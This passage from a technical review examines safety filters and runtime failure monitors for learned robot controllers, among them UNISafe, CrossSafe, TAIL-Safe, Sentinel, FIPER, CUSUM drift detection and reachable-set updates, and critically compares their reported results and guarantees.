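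World models learn to produce states like those in their training data, so they may predict a familiar state for an unfamiliar action. If the data contain no failures of the kind that action would cause, the predicted state is a safe one. The value function makes this error worse because it takes the maximum over all actions. One wrongly predicted escape is enough to label a state safe, and the recursion passes the label on to earlier states. The safety policy learns to maximise the same value, so it may choose the action whose outcome was wrongly predicted.

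The check has to cover the current state and the action together, because a wrong prediction can look familiar too. Seo and colleagues compared this with checking only the predicted state, using a car whose training data contained no failures. The filter labelled 44% of the unsafe states as safe when it was based on how common each predicted state was in the data, and 12% when it was based on how common each pair of state and action was.

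### UNISafe

UNISafe, a method from Seo and colleagues, adds a measure of the world model's uncertainty to the latent state and treats high uncertainty as a failure. The measure comes from an ensemble of five to ten small networks, each trained to predict the mean and variance of the next latent state from the current latent state z and action a. Their predictions are usually similar where they had plenty of training data, but may differ elsewhere.

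Disagreement alone is not a good measure, because some outcomes are random however much data the model has. UNISafe therefore compares the spread of the combined prediction with the spread that the individual networks report:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution).

H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. UNISafe uses H = −ln ∫p², for which u has an exact formula. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero, even if that distribution is wide. Suppose two networks predict positions for a block that are 1 cm apart. If both predict a standard deviation of 1 cm, u is about 0.12, because noise could explain most of the difference. If both predict 0.2 cm, u is 0.69, close to the maximum for two networks with equal standard deviations.

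The new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. The rest of the method stays the same, with value function and safety policy learning from imagined futures. A state is now unsafe if the robot cannot avoid both known failures and unreliable predictions. The filter can therefore turn the robot back before it enters unfamiliar conditions, which a detector that only raises an alarm does not do. In exchange, the robot has to avoid unfamiliar states that are actually safe.

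UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state. If u exceeds ε even for the safety policy's action, for example because the camera image differs greatly from the training images, the robot stops and waits for a person.

### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

UNISafe sets the threshold ε by conformal prediction on recorded trajectories held out from training, of which there were 100 in a simulated block task. For each trajectory, it finds the level of u that only 5% of the steps exceed. It then sets ε to the 96th smallest of the 100 levels. With probability at least 95%, a new trajectory from the same distribution will have u above ε in at most 5% of its steps.

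The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed hazards, which are dangerous transitions with u below ε. Calibrating for missed hazards would require examples of the unfamiliar situations, which are by definition missing from the data. The ensemble's members can also all make the same wrong prediction, as the five versions of TaxiNet did. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions, and that they have no guarantee for the complete filter. Once the filter changes the robot's actions, the robot's trajectories may also stop following the distribution of the recorded ones.

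Whether the threshold catches hazards therefore has to be tested experimentally. Seo and colleagues did this with the simulated car, using training data from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the failure region.

| Uncertainty threshold | Unsafe states labelled safe | Safe states labelled unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 3% | 15% |
| Calibrated value | 5% | 7% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 56% | 1% |

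The calibrated threshold worked well here, but raising it slightly made the filter miss most of the unsafe states. Checking the false-alarm guarantee would not reveal this mistake, because a higher threshold causes fewer false alarms.

UNISafe's benefit also depends on what the training data contain. In another car test, the data consisted of 1,000 careful drives and 50 random ones, a few of which hit the obstacle. The plain latent filter labelled 30% of the unsafe states safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. When the data included 500 random drives, the two filters were equally accurate. This test gave UNISafe some help that a real robot would not have, by using the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the arena.

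### Pulling out blocks

In the simulated block task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, including failures. The table gives results over 1,000 starting positions. The last row shows UNISafe with a different uncertainty measure, the variance of the ensemble's mean predictions, which does not separate missing knowledge from random noise.

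| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The ensemble variance gave the lowest failure rate, but the robot completed fewer tasks than it did with no filter. The standard version of UNISafe failed slightly more often but completed far more tasks.

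UNISafe overrode the task policy about five times as often as the plain latent filter. Both used the same threshold on the value function, so the comparison does not show how the plain filter would perform if it intervened more often. But frequent intervention alone is not enough to prevent failures. One method, which made the learned values more pessimistic for unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty, overrode 55% of steps, and the robot still failed 41% of the time.

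Seo and colleagues also changed the size, weight and friction of the blocks. They ran both versions of the task with two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating 200 safe demonstrations. The table gives the failure rates.

| Task policy | Blocks | No filter | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | Original | 41% | 30% | 20% |
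| Reinforcement learning | Changed | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Imitation | Original | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Imitation | Changed | 58% | 62% | 31% |

The plain filter had almost no effect on the reinforcement-learning policy once the blocks changed, and the imitation policy failed more often with it than without it. UNISafe reduced failures in all four cases, but the imitation policy failed twice as often on the changed blocks as on the original ones. The imitation policy also left about 30% of its tasks unfinished with either set of blocks.

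Seo and colleagues tested the filters on a real arm with the game Jenga, in which players move blocks from within a tower to its top without making it collapse. The training data contained 90 collapses, far fewer than the ways in which a tower can fall. They replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had brought the tower down and let each filter override the commands. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the plain latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. They had given the plain filter a higher value threshold to make it intervene earlier, so insufficient tuning is a less likely explanation here than in the block task. The replays test only whether a filter can prevent a collapse, because a recorded sequence cannot adapt and finish the task after an override.

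The filter also let the robot continue when the target block had a new colour, because the uncertainty stayed below the threshold. The robot stopped when the images differed much more from the training data. The arrangement of the tower was nearly the same in all the training data, and Seo and colleagues say the world model cannot reliably filter actions on a completely different tower.

### One filter for several robots

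Many general-purpose policies command only the motion of the robot's hand. Two arms can move their hands along the same path while their elbows take different routes, so the movement may be safe for one arm and cause a collision for the other. *CrossSafe* (September 2026) trains one latent safety filter for several robots and tests it on a robot not used in training.

The filter represents a robot as a sequence of vectors, one for each moving link. Each vector describes the link's position, orientation and velocity, with positions divided by the arm's reach so that large and small arms are comparable. An attention mechanism combines these vectors with image features, using learned weights that depend on each feature's distance and direction from the link. The value network scores the proposed action for every link and takes a smooth approximation of the lowest score. The safety policy outputs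 one angle change per joint. Because the same networks process every link, they work on arms with different numbers of joints.

This filter has no world model, unlike those of Nakamura and colleagues. It learns from runs in a simulator, which also supplies the distance to the obstacle, used as the margin h. Its image and robot features come from a fixed encoder taken from HoloBrain-0, an existing robot model.

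The experiments used five two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. A drinks carton stood in the way, and the planner that controlled the robots did not account for it. Each filter was trained on four robots and tested on all five, with 50 runs for every combination of robot and task. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

| Robot | No filter | Filter trained on this robot and three others | Filter trained only on the other four |
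| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

The filter reduced collisions on four of the five held-out robots and increased them on Piper. Franka-Panda is the hardest test of transfer because it has seven joints per arm and the other four have six. The filter reduced collisions only slightly on this robot, but a version without the link velocities and the distance-based attention raised the collision rate to 76.0%. Averaged over all held-out robots, that simpler version did almost as well as the full one, with collisions in 51.5% of runs and a higher task success rate.

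Each held-out result comes from a single trained filter, and the results varied considerably. ARX-X5 and UR5-WSG even had fewer collisions with a filter that had never trained on them than with one that had. Training on more robots seems to help. Filters trained on one robot had an average collision rate of 54.4% on the other robots, compared with 49.8% for filters trained on four. The robots were held out only from the filter's training, and HoloBrain-0 itself may have been trained on all five.

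Some of the reduction in collisions came from robots that no longer did their tasks. Aloha-AgileX had the largest reduction, from 66.4% to 13.3%, but its task success fell from 24.0% to 2.2%. Across all robots, success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% with filters trained on the robot, and to 29.4% with filters that were not.

Discounting enlarges the learned safe set, which may explain some of the remaining collisions. *CrossSafe* uses γ = 0.9 at 25 steps per second, so the filter looks ahead only ten steps on average, or 0.4 seconds. Seo and colleagues used a final γ of 0.9999 for their car and block filters.

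The method has no formal guarantee, though the paper suggests calibrating the value function with conformal prediction or scenario optimisation to obtain a probabilistic one. The filter has also not run on a physical robot. The simulator can wait while the filter evaluates each step, which takes 73 milliseconds on the graphics processor used in the experiments, but this is too slow for a moving robot because a control step lasts 40 milliseconds.

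## Monitoring the boundary at runtime

Even a valid certificate can't detect a change in conditions, such as the robot driving onto a wet road. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the robot is approaching failure or has left its assumed conditions. It may track the robot's motion, its distance from a learned boundary, the inputs and outputs of its policy, or a slow drift in any of these. In every case, the monitor must raise the alarm early enough for the robot to act on it.

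### The cost of a late alarm

At 20 m/s, the braking car travels 10 m in half a second. If it takes that long to detect the danger and apply the brakes, the car needs 35 m to stop on the dry road instead of 25 m, and 60 m on the wet road instead of 50 m. In general, a delay of τ seconds moves the boundary from v²/(2a) to vτ + v²/(2a). If a filter ignores the delay and orders full braking 25 m from the wall on the dry road, the car starts to slow down 15 m from the wall and hits it at about 13 m/s.

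Computation causes only part of a monitor's delay. A single odd reading may be noise, so waiting for several reduces false alarms but also delays the real ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and the time of the alarm.

### Comparing observed motion with the model

The proof for a Hamilton–Jacobi safety filter holds only if the disturbance stays within its bound. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* describes how to check this in flight. The robot subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts for the current command from its measured acceleration, and the difference is the disturbance at that state.

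A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements, turns these remainders into a mean and a standard deviation σ for every state. The standard deviation is small near states the robot has visited and larger elsewhere. The safety analysis uses the mean ± 1.96σ as its disturbance bound, which contains the disturbance at any single state with 95% probability. A solver then computes V from this bound.

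Solving for V takes seconds or minutes, so the robot keeps using the old V while new measurements arrive. After each measurement, the monitor updates the Gaussian process and computes λ, the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies within the old bound. λ starts at 95%. It falls to 83% if new measurements move the estimated mean by one standard deviation, and to 48% if they move it by two. Once λ drops below a chosen threshold, the fallback policy takes over, even if V is positive, and steers towards states with higher V. The task policy regains control when λ recovers.

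This check guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the fallback policy keeps V from falling at that instant. A stronger guarantee requires the disturbance bound to hold only on a single surface V = α, for some α between zero and the robot's current value of V. The robot would have to cross that surface to leave the region inside it, and the fallback policy prevents the crossing. But computing the probability that the bound holds on the whole surface is slow, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. The flight tests used the weaker check.

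In these tests, a quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m while it learned to follow a changing target height. One flight tested the safety filter without the monitor. The learned controller started with all its weights at zero, so the quadrotor immediately fell. The filter, which was set to allow for a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s², applied full thrust before the quadrotor reached the floor. After about a minute, the controller could roughly follow the target, and the quadrotor had not crashed.

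In another flight, the drone replaced its initial bound with one computed from only ten seconds of data, and the new bound was too narrow. The measured disturbances soon approached its edge, so the monitor repeatedly handed control to the fallback policy, which kept the drone away from the floor until a better bound was ready.

The last test introduced a disturbance that nobody had modelled. About 45 seconds into the flight, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor that blew at the drone from the side. Without the monitor, the drone hit the ground several times, although its filter allowed for disturbances of up to 2 m/s². With the monitor, the drone detected the mismatch near the floor and avoided that region for the rest of the flight.

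The fan's effect grew as the drone descended, so the drone could measure a mild disturbance while it still had room to climb. The braking car gets no such warning on a wet road, because it moves exactly as it would on a dry road until the filter commands braking above 4 m/s². A filter that switches at the dry-road boundary first commands such braking 25 m from the wall, but the car needs 50 m to stop on the wet road.

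### Distance to a learned boundary

A policy that works from camera images usually has no explicit dynamics model to check. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, therefore trained a value function for a fixed robot-arm policy and monitored its sign. They score each state and proposed action on three criteria:

- Visibility: the target object is in the camera's view, ideally near the centre.
- Recognizability: the policy's image encoder produces an output similar to those from the demonstrations.
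- Graspability: the action brings the hand close to a good grasp.

A small network, WeightNet, combines the three scores into a margin h(s, a), which is positive if the situation is acceptable. The weights on the scores change during the task, because the object has to be visible as the hand approaches, but the hand inevitably blocks the view when it grasps. With equal weights, the combined score classified none of 152 successful runs as safe.

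The monitored function Q(s, a) estimates the smallest margin from now until the end of the run if the robot takes action a and then follows its policy. The training targets are computed backwards from the end of each recorded run:

y_t = min{h(s_t, a_t), γ · y_{t+1}}.

The last target is +1 if the robot completed the task and −1 if it did not. Q therefore also scores a harmless failure, such as a missed grasp, as unsafe.

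Training Q requires many failures, which Ahmed and Begum collected in a reconstruction of the real scene. They took 100 photographs and used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. The process took about 20 minutes. They then ran the policy about 500 times per task in the reconstruction, moving objects by up to 5 cm, rotating them by up to 30° and adding noise. About 40% of the runs failed.

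The robot carries out the policy's action if Q is at least zero. Otherwise, the recovery step changes the action slightly in the direction that increases Q fastest, up to ten times. If Q is still negative after that, the robot stops.

For this to work, Q needs a useful slope as well as the right sign. Ahmed and Begum limited how sharply Q can change and added a training term that makes it peak at the actions from successful runs. They compared it with a classifier of the same design trained only to label steps as safe or unsafe. The classifier ranked a random unsafe step as more dangerous than a random safe one 98.7% of the time, but its output was almost flat in 97% of the unsafe states. Following its slope led to a safe action in 7% of cases, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. A reference version of Q determined whether the corrected actions were safe, so this test did not show whether the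 robot would have completed its task.

The robot tests used two tasks with displaced and rotated objects: picking up a particular sweet, and placing an object in a bowl.

| Task | Setting | Runs per condition | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a sweet | Simulation | 200 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Picking up a sweet | Real robot | 50 | 25.0% | 100% |
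| Placing in a bowl | Simulation | 200 | 23.3% | 100% |
| Placing in a bowl | Real robot | 50 | 20.0% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but some figures cannot be exact, because 25.0% of 50 runs is 12.5 runs and 23.3% of 200 is 46.6. The warning time is also unclear. The main text gives an average of 410 milliseconds before failure, but the appendix gives 23 milliseconds, which is less than one 50-millisecond step of the robot's 20 Hz controller. A car moving at 20 m/s covers about 8 m in 410 milliseconds and about half a metre in 23 milliseconds.

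### What "guaranteed" means in TAIL-Safe

In the abstract published with the conference proceedings, Ahmed and Begum describe a set of states from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed". In the paper's own abstract, they write only that the policy "empirically succeeds" from these states, and in the text they call the states an empirical safe set.

TAIL-Safe's recovery step is inspired by Nagumo's condition, which requires a control that keeps the robot's velocity from pointing out of the safe set. TAIL-Safe can't check this condition because it has no dynamics model. Instead, it uses the slope of Q with respect to the action, an approach Ahmed and Begum call a heuristic.

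A small enough recovery step raises Q wherever the slope of Q is not zero, but Q is the network's output, so the robot becomes safer only if that output is correct. The proof that the step raises Q also has a gap, because it uses a limit on the slope of Q where it needs a limit on how quickly the slope changes.

The evidence that Q is correct comes from tests. Ahmed and Begum report that it labelled 0.84% of unsafe states as safe on held-out data. The appendix gives the same figure for a set of 270 runs, the same size as WeightNet's training set, so the test may not have been fully independent. The reconstructed scene is another source of error because it reproduces how objects look but not contact forces. The reconstruction had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot.

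With 50 successes in 50 runs, the rollout bound puts the failure rate for each task at most at about 6%, with 95% confidence. This applies only to the tested conditions. Ahmed and Begum limit their claim to objects displaced by at most 5 cm and rotated by at most 30°, in light that leaves them visible. They say the predictions of Q become unreliable beyond those limits.

### Checking whether the policy contradicts itself

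Monitoring a policy's outputs does not require a dynamics model or recorded failures. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) does this for diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Such a policy plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first few, and plans again. Consecutive plans overlap in time, so the policy predicts some actions twice.

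If two successive plans differ greatly, the policy may be behaving erratically. But they can also differ because the policy chooses at random between valid routes, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Agia and colleagues therefore generate many plans at each step and compare their distribution with that of the previous step. Their monitor adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the level that 95% of successful calibration runs stayed below.

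This check misses a policy that consistently does the wrong thing, such as placing an object in the wrong spot. Agia and colleagues' full monitor, Sentinel, therefore also uses a vision-language model to check from video whether the robot is making progress. GPT-4o, the model they used, took 14 seconds on average to respond, so this part is suitable only for failures that are not urgent.

In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box of a size not seen in training. The policy still succeeded in 41% of these runs, so the task tests whether a monitor can distinguish unfamiliar conditions from failure.

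| Monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency of plans | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Video and language model | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
| Sentinel (both) | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |
| Variance of the policy's actions | 28% | 0% | 17.3 s |
| Unfamiliarity of the policy's image encoding | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |

The last monitor was by far the fastest, but it raised an alarm in every run, including all the successful ones.

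When the changed conditions mostly led to consistent mistakes, the comparison of plans detected only 44% of failures, while Sentinel detected 93%. In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

Conformal prediction limits how often the comparison of plans raises false alarms on new runs from the calibration distribution. Agia and colleagues had only ten calibration runs for the chair task, so the false-alarm bound for that task cannot be below 1 in 11, or about 9%. As with UNISafe, the guarantee does not limit missed failures. Agia and colleagues also state that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

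### Predicting failure from two signals

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, presents FIPER, a method that aims to warn of failures earlier. It raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

Two networks measure how unfamiliar an observation is. Both receive the policy's encoding of the camera images. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs are similar for familiar observations and tend to diverge for new ones.

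FIPER estimates uncertainty by generating many plans from the same observation and computing their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading because it can be large even when the policy has two clear options, such as when half the plans pass an obstacle closely on the left and half closely on the right. The entropy is low in this case and rises when the plans are spread over the whole space.

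FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent steps. Sentinel sums over the whole run, so its total grows with the run's length, and failed runs often last longer. Römer and colleagues found that methods using such totals detect many failures mainly because the runs are long, so the alarm comes late.

FIPER was tested on three simulated and two real tasks. The table shows averages over the five tasks, with alarm time given as a share of the time limit.

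| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both scores high | Separate for each time step | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high | Band around the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The best-known result, 92% of failures detected after 30% of the available time, comes from the first row. FIPER's mathematical limit on false alarms does not cover that version, because its thresholds are correct only for each time step separately, and every step adds another chance of a false alarm. The limit does cover the band and the constant threshold when both scores must be high to raise an alarm, but only for successful runs under familiar conditions.

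These false-alarm rates matter most when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 5% of 1,000 runs, the version in the first row would detect 46 of the 50 failures and raise about 330 false alarms, so only one alarm in eight would be real. With the band, about one in five would be real, but 14 of the 50 failures would go undetected.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers set up a monitor. Agia and colleagues report that their method of comparing plans has an accuracy above 90%, with failures and successes weighted equally, on a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues measured 71% for the same method with the same task data. They averaged over ten threshold levels and chose one window length for all five tasks, which may explain the difference.

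### Detecting slow drift

Worn brakes or a slightly misaligned camera may never produce a reading that looks alarming by itself. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, adds up weak evidence over time. It can be combined with conformal p-values, which show how unusual each new score is compared with n calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

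If conditions have not changed, p is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. After a shift that raises the scores, small values become more common. The monitor keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero, and updates it after each reading:

S ← max{0, S + ln(1/(2√p))}.

The added term is positive if p is below 0.25 and negative if p is above 0.25. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long normal period from building up a negative total that would later hide a change. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold c. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, the average time until a false alarm is at least e^c readings.

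Setting c = 6.9 limits false alarms to an average of about one every 1,000 readings. Suppose the car's brakes begin to wear and every reading has p = 0.06. No single reading would trigger an alarm at the usual 5% level, but each adds 0.71 to S, so the test raises an alarm after ten readings. At ten readings a second, however, 1,000 readings take less than two minutes. Limiting false alarms to an average of one a day requires c = 13.7, which reduces their rate by a factor of almost 900 but only doubles the time needed to detect the same drift, to 20 readings.

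These figures assume independent readings, but consecutive readings from a moving robot are usually similar. One unusual moment can produce ten small p-values in a row, so false alarms may be much more frequent than calculated. Using one score per run reduces this problem, but then drift takes several runs to detect. The test also detects any rise in the score, whether or not the robot has become less safe.

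### Safety on average over time

Adaptive conformal prediction continuously adjusts a safety margin without first having to detect that conditions have changed. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta et al., 2025) uses it to predict collisions. A network predicts a car's next five states from its last five. The monitor subtracts the required clearance from the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle, and raises an alarm if the result is less than C, a threshold that allows for prediction error.

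The threshold is the (1 − α_t) quantile of past prediction errors. Once the true outcome is known, the monitor updates the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − e_t).

Here α is the target error rate, η is the learning rate, and e_t is 1 if the last error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use α = 0.1 and η = 0.005. Each error above the threshold then lowers α_t by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each error within the threshold raises α_t by 0.0005.

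Unlike robust conformal prediction, this method needs no limit on the shift. Whatever the data, the share of wrong bounds over T steps differs from 10% by at most 181/T. However, the longest runs in one of Lin and colleagues' tests had 200 steps, where the guarantee allows a difference of 90 percentage points, so every bound could be wrong. The allowed difference falls to five points after about 3,600 steps.

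A long run with the correct average error rate can still contain a dangerous period. If a shift begins when α_t is 0.1 and the prediction errors keep growing, the monitor can be wrong 23 times in a row before α_t falls below zero and the threshold becomes infinite. At ten updates a second, this takes 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 46 m. The monitor also detects each mistake late, because it must wait for the predicted period to end. Needlessly cautious bounds during easy driving can also offset wrong ones during a difficult moment, leaving the average correct.

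A larger threshold causes more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues add incremental learning to make the predictions more accurate. They save the cases with large prediction errors, group them by similar motion, and train an additional predictor for each group. During operation, the monitor uses the predictor whose group best matches the car's recent motion. This helps when a shift lasts or returns, but not when the shift first appears.

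The tests used a simulated model car that drove along corridors using 21 distance-sensing laser beams. When five beams were missing, the predictions alone warned of 48% of collisions. Ordinary conformal prediction raised this to 56%, while the robust version lowered it to 45%. Adaptive conformal prediction with incremental learning detected the largest share in nearly all tests. The monitor could warn of a collision at most five time steps ahead. It received the exact positions of the car and the walls, so the missing beams affected only the driving policy.

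### Detectors under unfamiliar shifts

Unfamiliar data do not always lead to failure. Lin and colleagues changed the gravity and the pole in a simulated balancing task, and the controller often kept the pole upright even when its motion was very different from the training data. A monitor that reacts to novelty would have raised needless alarms in those cases.

The opposite error occurs when a policy fails without appearing uncertain. Ahmed and Begum trained five versions of their policy and used disagreement among them as a warning signal. This signal ranked unsafe steps above safe ones only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, because the five versions tended to choose the same wrong action. UNISafe also uses disagreement within an ensemble, but its networks predict what an action will do rather than which action to take.

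Another approach is to look for signs of failure in the policy's internal activations. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) recorded activations of OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language-action policy, during five simulated tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear classifier on the recorded activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

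In failed runs with the black rectangle, the classifier ranked a step shortly before failure above an earlier step 97.2% of the time. A score based on disagreement between the policy's actions for slightly altered images did so 49.6% of the time. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead, without retraining the classifier, its score fell to 68.9%. Changing the colours caused no failures in 100 runs, so this could not test the classifier.

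Even the 97.2% may be optimistic, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise those particular runs. Mahato and Ren therefore describe the result as a separation found in hindsight, not as prediction on independent runs.

The classifier also raised too many warnings for practical use. Its threshold was set so that 95% of steps under normal conditions stayed below it, but even on the runs used to set it, the classifier started an average of 3.3 new warnings per run. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because the policy failed in 43 of 100 normal runs in the main test. The warnings were active only 2.6% of the time, so a false-alarm rate that looks low per step can still interrupt a robot several times per task.

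## Recomputing the safe region during deployment

When a monitor detects that conditions have changed, the robot needs a new boundary quickly. Suppose rain starts while the braking car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The car now needs 50 m to stop on the wet road, so its safety filter must have the new boundary within half a second. If the boundary takes one second to arrive, the car starts braking at 40 m and hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

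The robot can look up a safe-region boundary that engineers computed in advance, modify its current boundary, or recompute the boundary from scratch on board.

### Looking up a boundary computed in advance

For the car, the formula p − v²/(2a) gives the safety value for any braking deceleration a, so only a needs updating when the road surface changes. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) extends this idea to systems without such a formula. It treats a condition β that may change, such as the maximum turn rate, as an extra state variable whose rate of change is zero. DeepReach then learns V(x, T, β) for a range of β at once. During operation, evaluating the network once at the current β gives the new value. Sahin and colleagues' friction-dependent filter for cars works the same way.

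Training on Air3D with a variable turn-rate limit took 75 minutes, hardly longer than with a fixed limit. Borquez and colleagues also trained a network for landing a rocket on a drifting platform, a problem with six state variables and one parameter. The simulated rocket landed when its controller used the platform's current position and missed when it used the original position. Their largest problem involved three vehicles, with nine state variables in total and three parameters for the collision distances between the vehicles. They tested everything in simulation and gave no formal guarantee for the learned boundaries.

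The method covers only changes that someone has expressed as numbers and included in the training range. A few numbers can describe a weaker engine or a stronger wind, but not an unfamiliar room full of obstacles.

### A quadruped filter with LiDAR input

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) therefore give the value network a LiDAR scan, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 100 directions. They use a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Its legs have far too many state variables for a grid, so the safety analysis uses only the robot's position and heading, and treats forward speed and turn rate as the controls. Any difference between the commanded and actual motion, for example from slipping, counts as a disturbance. The network also receives separate bounds on the disturbances in position and heading.

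To produce training data, they generated 1,000 random scenes with one to ten round obstacles and random disturbance bounds, and solved each on a grid of 600,000 cells. This took 35 minutes, and training the network took another eight hours. Using conformal prediction, they then found that the network overestimated the value by more than 0.49 m in at most 1% of cases from the validation scenes. The filter therefore intervenes once the predicted value falls to 0.49 m.

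During operation, the robot estimates the disturbance bounds from its own motion. It uses its past commands to predict its displacement over two seconds, subtracts this from its actual displacement, and divides the difference by two seconds. It collects these estimates over another two seconds, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound at the mean plus two standard deviations.

The main comparison is with Agile But Safe (ABS), an earlier system that trains a fast running policy together with a recovery policy. Its value function applies only to that running policy, so engineers must retrain the value function whenever they change the policy. Lin and colleagues approximate V_best instead, so they can use one filter with many controllers. Each row of the table covers 100 simulated runs with random obstacles, payloads and friction. Speeds are averages over successful runs.

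| Task controller | Filter | Reached the goal | Collided | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABS running policy | None | 75% | 25% | 2.10 m/s |
| ABS running policy | ABS | 80% | 20% | 2.03 m/s |
| ABS running policy | LiDAR filter | 91% | 9% | 1.22 m/s |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | None | 72% | 28% | 1.36 m/s |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | LiDAR filter | 100% | 0% | 0.97 m/s |
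| Planner that ignores obstacles | None | 20% | 80% | 1.70 m/s |
| Planner that ignores obstacles | LiDAR filter | 91% | 8% | 1.04 m/s |

The LiDAR filter prevented more collisions than ABS but slowed the robot much more. With the ABS running policy, the LiDAR filter was active 59% of the time, compared with 3% for the ABS filter. The LiDAR filter needed both the disturbance bounds and the 0.49 m margin. With the planner that ignores obstacles, success fell from 91% to 21% without the disturbance estimates and to 45% without the margin.

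The real robot had to cross a course of walls and round obstacles, and in half the tests an oil-soaked tarpaulin lay just before the first obstacle. On the normal floor, the ABS running policy succeeded in nine of ten runs with the ABS filter and in all ten with the LiDAR filter. On the slippery floor, it succeeded in two of ten runs with the ABS filter and eight of ten with the LiDAR filter. Across all five controllers, the LiDAR filter raised successes from 19 to 47 out of 50 on the normal floor and from 2 to 40 out of 50 on the slippery one.

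Nine of the ten failures on the slippery floor were collisions. Lin and colleagues note that the disturbance bounds unavoidably take some time to rise. Each estimate averages over two seconds, so if the robot suddenly starts to slip at 0.8 m/s, the newest estimate half a second later is only 0.2 m/s. At its top commanded speed of 2 m/s, the robot covers a metre in that half second.

The filter was also too conservative in narrow corridors, which look unlike the training scenes. To get the robot through them, Lin and colleagues removed the safety margin and used only the part of the scan within a 90° cone in front of the robot. The conformal bound does not apply to those runs. They also caution that the bound may not carry over from the validation scenes to the real world.

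### Repairing the existing boundary

A robot can also correct its old boundary when nobody has computed one for the new conditions. The usual grid method starts from the margin h and works backwards in time. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) starts from the old value function instead, which it calls a warm start.

Herbert and colleagues prove that the converged result never exceeds the true new value, so apart from numerical errors, it never labels an unsafe state as safe. The result equals the true new value if the starting function was at least as high as that value everywhere. This is the case when conditions have become worse because the failure set has grown, the controls are weaker or the disturbance is stronger. When conditions have improved, the old function is too low, and the iteration may stop at a lower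 solution of the reachability equation, whose safe set is smaller than necessary. In practice, they nearly always obtained the exact solution.

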